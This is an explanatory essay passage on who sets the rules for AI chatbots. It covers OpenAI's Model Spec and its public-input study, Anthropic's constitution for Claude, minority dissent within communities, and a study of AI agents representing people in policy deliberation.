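OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version), its published rules for model behaviour, gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. Root rules come first, and no message to the model can override them. System rules come second, and only OpenAI can set or change them. Developers' instructions come next, then users' instructions. Guidelines come last, and context can override them even without an explicit instruction. For example, if a user asks the model to talk like a pirate, the guideline against swearing no longer applies.

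OpenAI places red-line principles above these levels and applies them to all its deployments. They rule out using its models for persecution, mass surveillance, and "targeted or scaled exclusion", among other things. An automated system that rejected every female applicant might well count as scaled exclusion, but the principles much less clearly cover a single piece of advice to one shop owner.

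For ChatGPT and its other consumer products, OpenAI adds that localisation should never override anything above the guideline level, except to comply with the law. A version for one country could change its tone, but not drop the default of being truthful. The exception gives governments a power that other communities lack, because a government can write its preference into law. OpenAI promises to be open about significant changes made to comply with the law. It encourages, but doesn't require, businesses that build on its models to follow the same principles for consumer products.

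OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains who makes these decisions. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Outsiders can send feedback or criticise the rules in public but have no vote. OpenAI argues that more intelligent models will still need written rules, because intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs between values to make. It also notes that its models don't yet fully follow the document, so a published limit describes partly how the models behave and partly how OpenAI intends them to behave.

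Anthropic relies more on explanation. In its summary of the constitution it released for Claude in January 2026, it says it wants the model to understand the reasons for its principles and apply them with judgement. It keeps a few "hard constraints" for especially high-stakes behaviour. Fortune (2026) reports that one is never to give meaningful help with a bioweapons attack. If a community wanted Claude to advise shop owners to prefer men, Claude would probably judge the request by the broader principles, and how it applies those is harder to predict than how it applies a fixed rule.

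According to Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, Amanda Askell wrote most of the text, with contributions from many people inside and outside the company and from several Claude models. Anyone may copy the document and adapt it for another model, but that wouldn't change Claude. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany considers the document a meaningful contribution to transparency, noting that it even discloses that Anthropic's own interests generally take precedence over those of users and operators. Publishing the rules is useful because it lets a community see what it is objecting to, even though it gives the community no say in them.

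Human-rights standards could set a limit that no single company wrote. Anthropic's 2023 constitution drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, and OpenAI calls human rights "paramount" to its mission. The Universal Declaration gives everyone the right to work, without distinction of sex, so it conflicts with the view that men have more right to jobs than women. It doesn't mention bribery or specify whether a chatbot may explain a discriminatory view, argue for it in a debate exercise, or only decline to recommend it. International human-rights bodies mostly hear complaints about governments, so in practice each company interprets the standard for its own model.

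### Who speaks for the community?

The people a rule harms may not be able to contest it. The woman who didn't get the job never sees the shop owner's conversation with the chatbot. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, gives the example of predictive policing, where the communities most affected by a model are the least able to get it corrected. He argues that alignment is a matter of governance. Someone has to decide whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what downsides, and affected people need a way to reopen the decision.

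A community's majority can also hide a conflict inside it. Suppose 80% of the men and 40% of the women in a town think men should have priority for jobs:

| | Share of the town | Men should have priority | No priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Women | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Everyone | 100% | 60% | 40% |

A majority label would record male priority as the town's value, even though most of the women it disadvantages reject it. Disaggregated data would show the split, but not how much extra weight, if any, a developer should give the women's objections. A minority of the women support the rule, so a developer who treated every woman as an opponent would misrepresent them.

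The problem gets worse when one person or institution supplies the values, such as the customer's expert who submits a CoSAlign config or a government that sets the values for a national version of a chatbot. OpenAI reports that governments want to build AI systems with the company and adapt them to their own context. It has been piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that includes local curricula and teaching methods. A school system can reasonably claim the right to choose its curriculum, but the same arrangement would be more worrying if a ministry defined the national view of women's work or of the opposition.

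Whoever describes a community can present a disputed custom as settled. ValueMulch's most expensive plan infers a community's constitution from surveillance and purchase records without asking anybody. Real developers who infer values from old data have better intentions, but they also end up with rules that no member has approved. Publishing the description, reporting how many members disagree with it, and letting members object before the provider adopts it would make such errors easier to find.

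Letting dissenters choose different settings solves only part of the problem. A woman who disagrees with her town can ask for career advice that ignores its view of men and jobs, but her settings don't affect what the chatbot tells the shop owner. This is a reason to give communities more freedom over advice that mainly affects the person asking, and less over advice that harms someone else. Some communities would reject that distinction because they regard a daughter's career as the whole family's business, so even a limit that protects dissenters favours some values over others.

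### Asking the public about the rules

If any limit favours some values, the people affected have a claim to help choose it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an early method for this, developed at Anthropic. Developers identify a target population, collect principles from it, train a model on those principles and evaluate the model. Identifying the population involves a political choice, because consulting a whole country may produce a very different constitution from consulting one town.

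OpenAI later consulted people about rules it had already written. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes its study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English and roughly a third living in the United States. Each person reviewed between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four candidate responses to each, and explained the ranking. One response came from GPT-4o, and OpenAI generated the other three to cover different realistic opinions.

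OpenAI compared these rankings with the Model Spec by having a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the document. People's rankings matched the model's about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. If the 80% counts pairs of responses, guessing would have produced 50%. Some of the agreement may also come from the ranking model's earlier training on human preference data.

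OpenAI then looked for changes that would bring the document closer to people's views. In one approach, a model proposed changes and tested whether they improved agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether people's explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things that the automated approach missed, for example that people would want the chatbot to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, but the researcher's approach is harder to scale up.

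OpenAI's study was closer to a consultation than to shared control, because company staff decided which proposals to adopt, defer or reject. OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant, and it concentrated on preferences shared across the crowd. It also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules with higher authority. Public input therefore had the least influence on the rules that users and developers can't override, which are the ones a dissenting community would most need to contest. The safety reason for this is that 1,000 people judging single conversations can't easily see risks such as mass manipulation.

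### Sending an AI representative

Most people don't have time to join every discussion about AI rules. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, November 2026), a study mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, tested whether AI agents could represent people in these discussions. An agent interviews a person, then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents, while another model drafts the group's policy.

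The researchers first ran 1,000 discussions in which agents representing simulated people had to write rules for swarms of AI agents. The participants agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. The researchers therefore switched to a task where conflict was unavoidable, in which the group divides a budget among four priorities. When the topic was privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data.

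In 5,947 further simulated discussions, they varied the instructions that each simulated person gave its agent. They measured influence as 100 minus the total variation distance, in percentage points, between the final budget and the person's preferred budget. If a person wants to divide the money 40/30/20/10 and the group settles on 25/25/25/25, the person's influence score is 80.

People had more influence when they told their agents to write longer messages, to be less cooperative, or to state their preferred numbers. Telling an agent to exaggerate those numbers also helped, but less than telling it to state them plainly. Agents that spoke later and agents based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence, while those based on Mistral Large had less. Telling an agent to use logical arguments instead of personal stories made no significant difference.

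These results come from simulated people, but they suggest that people who know how to instruct an agent, or have access to a better model, could have extra influence over the outcome. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a limited number of chances to speak, though they haven't tested this. A limit might reduce the advantage of long messages, but it wouldn't stop people from telling their agents to be stubborn.

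The researchers then recruited 746 people, using quotas to match the US population on age, gender, race or ethnicity, and political affiliation. Each person tried three ways of dividing an AI safety budget, in random order, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 10:

| Process | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| The person joins a discussion with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| An AI agent represents the person in the discussion | 6.9 |
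| A single AI interviews the person and writes the policy alone | 6.1 |

Anthis and colleagues report that representation closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and taking part directly. That figure matches a questionnaire people filled in after each process, but on the ratings in the table, representation closed only a little over half of the gap. For fairness, it closed 82% of the gap, and the remaining difference between being represented and taking part was not statistically significant.

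Participants who took part directly talked to AI agents, so the experiment didn't compare representation by an agent with a meeting of people. When asked to imagine that comparison, participants were evenly split. They generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, though one felt theirs had been "steamrolled". 80% were moderately or extremely worried that people could manipulate such a system. People also changed their own budgets slightly less when an agent spoke for them (13.9 percentage points, compared with 15.4). Using an agent may therefore save time but reduce the rethinking that discussion is supposed to encourage.

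Agents could also represent whole communities, as Anthis and colleagues point out. Whoever instructed such an agent would control how it described the community's values and how hard it pushed for them. If the town's council sent one agent to argue for male priority in hiring, the women who disagreed would be missing from the discussion. Giving every resident an agent would include them, but opposing sides can compromise on a budget more easily than on a rule about whom to hire. Before the discussion began, residents would still need to know whether a majority could decide the matter, or whether the provider would refuse such a rule however many people supported it.
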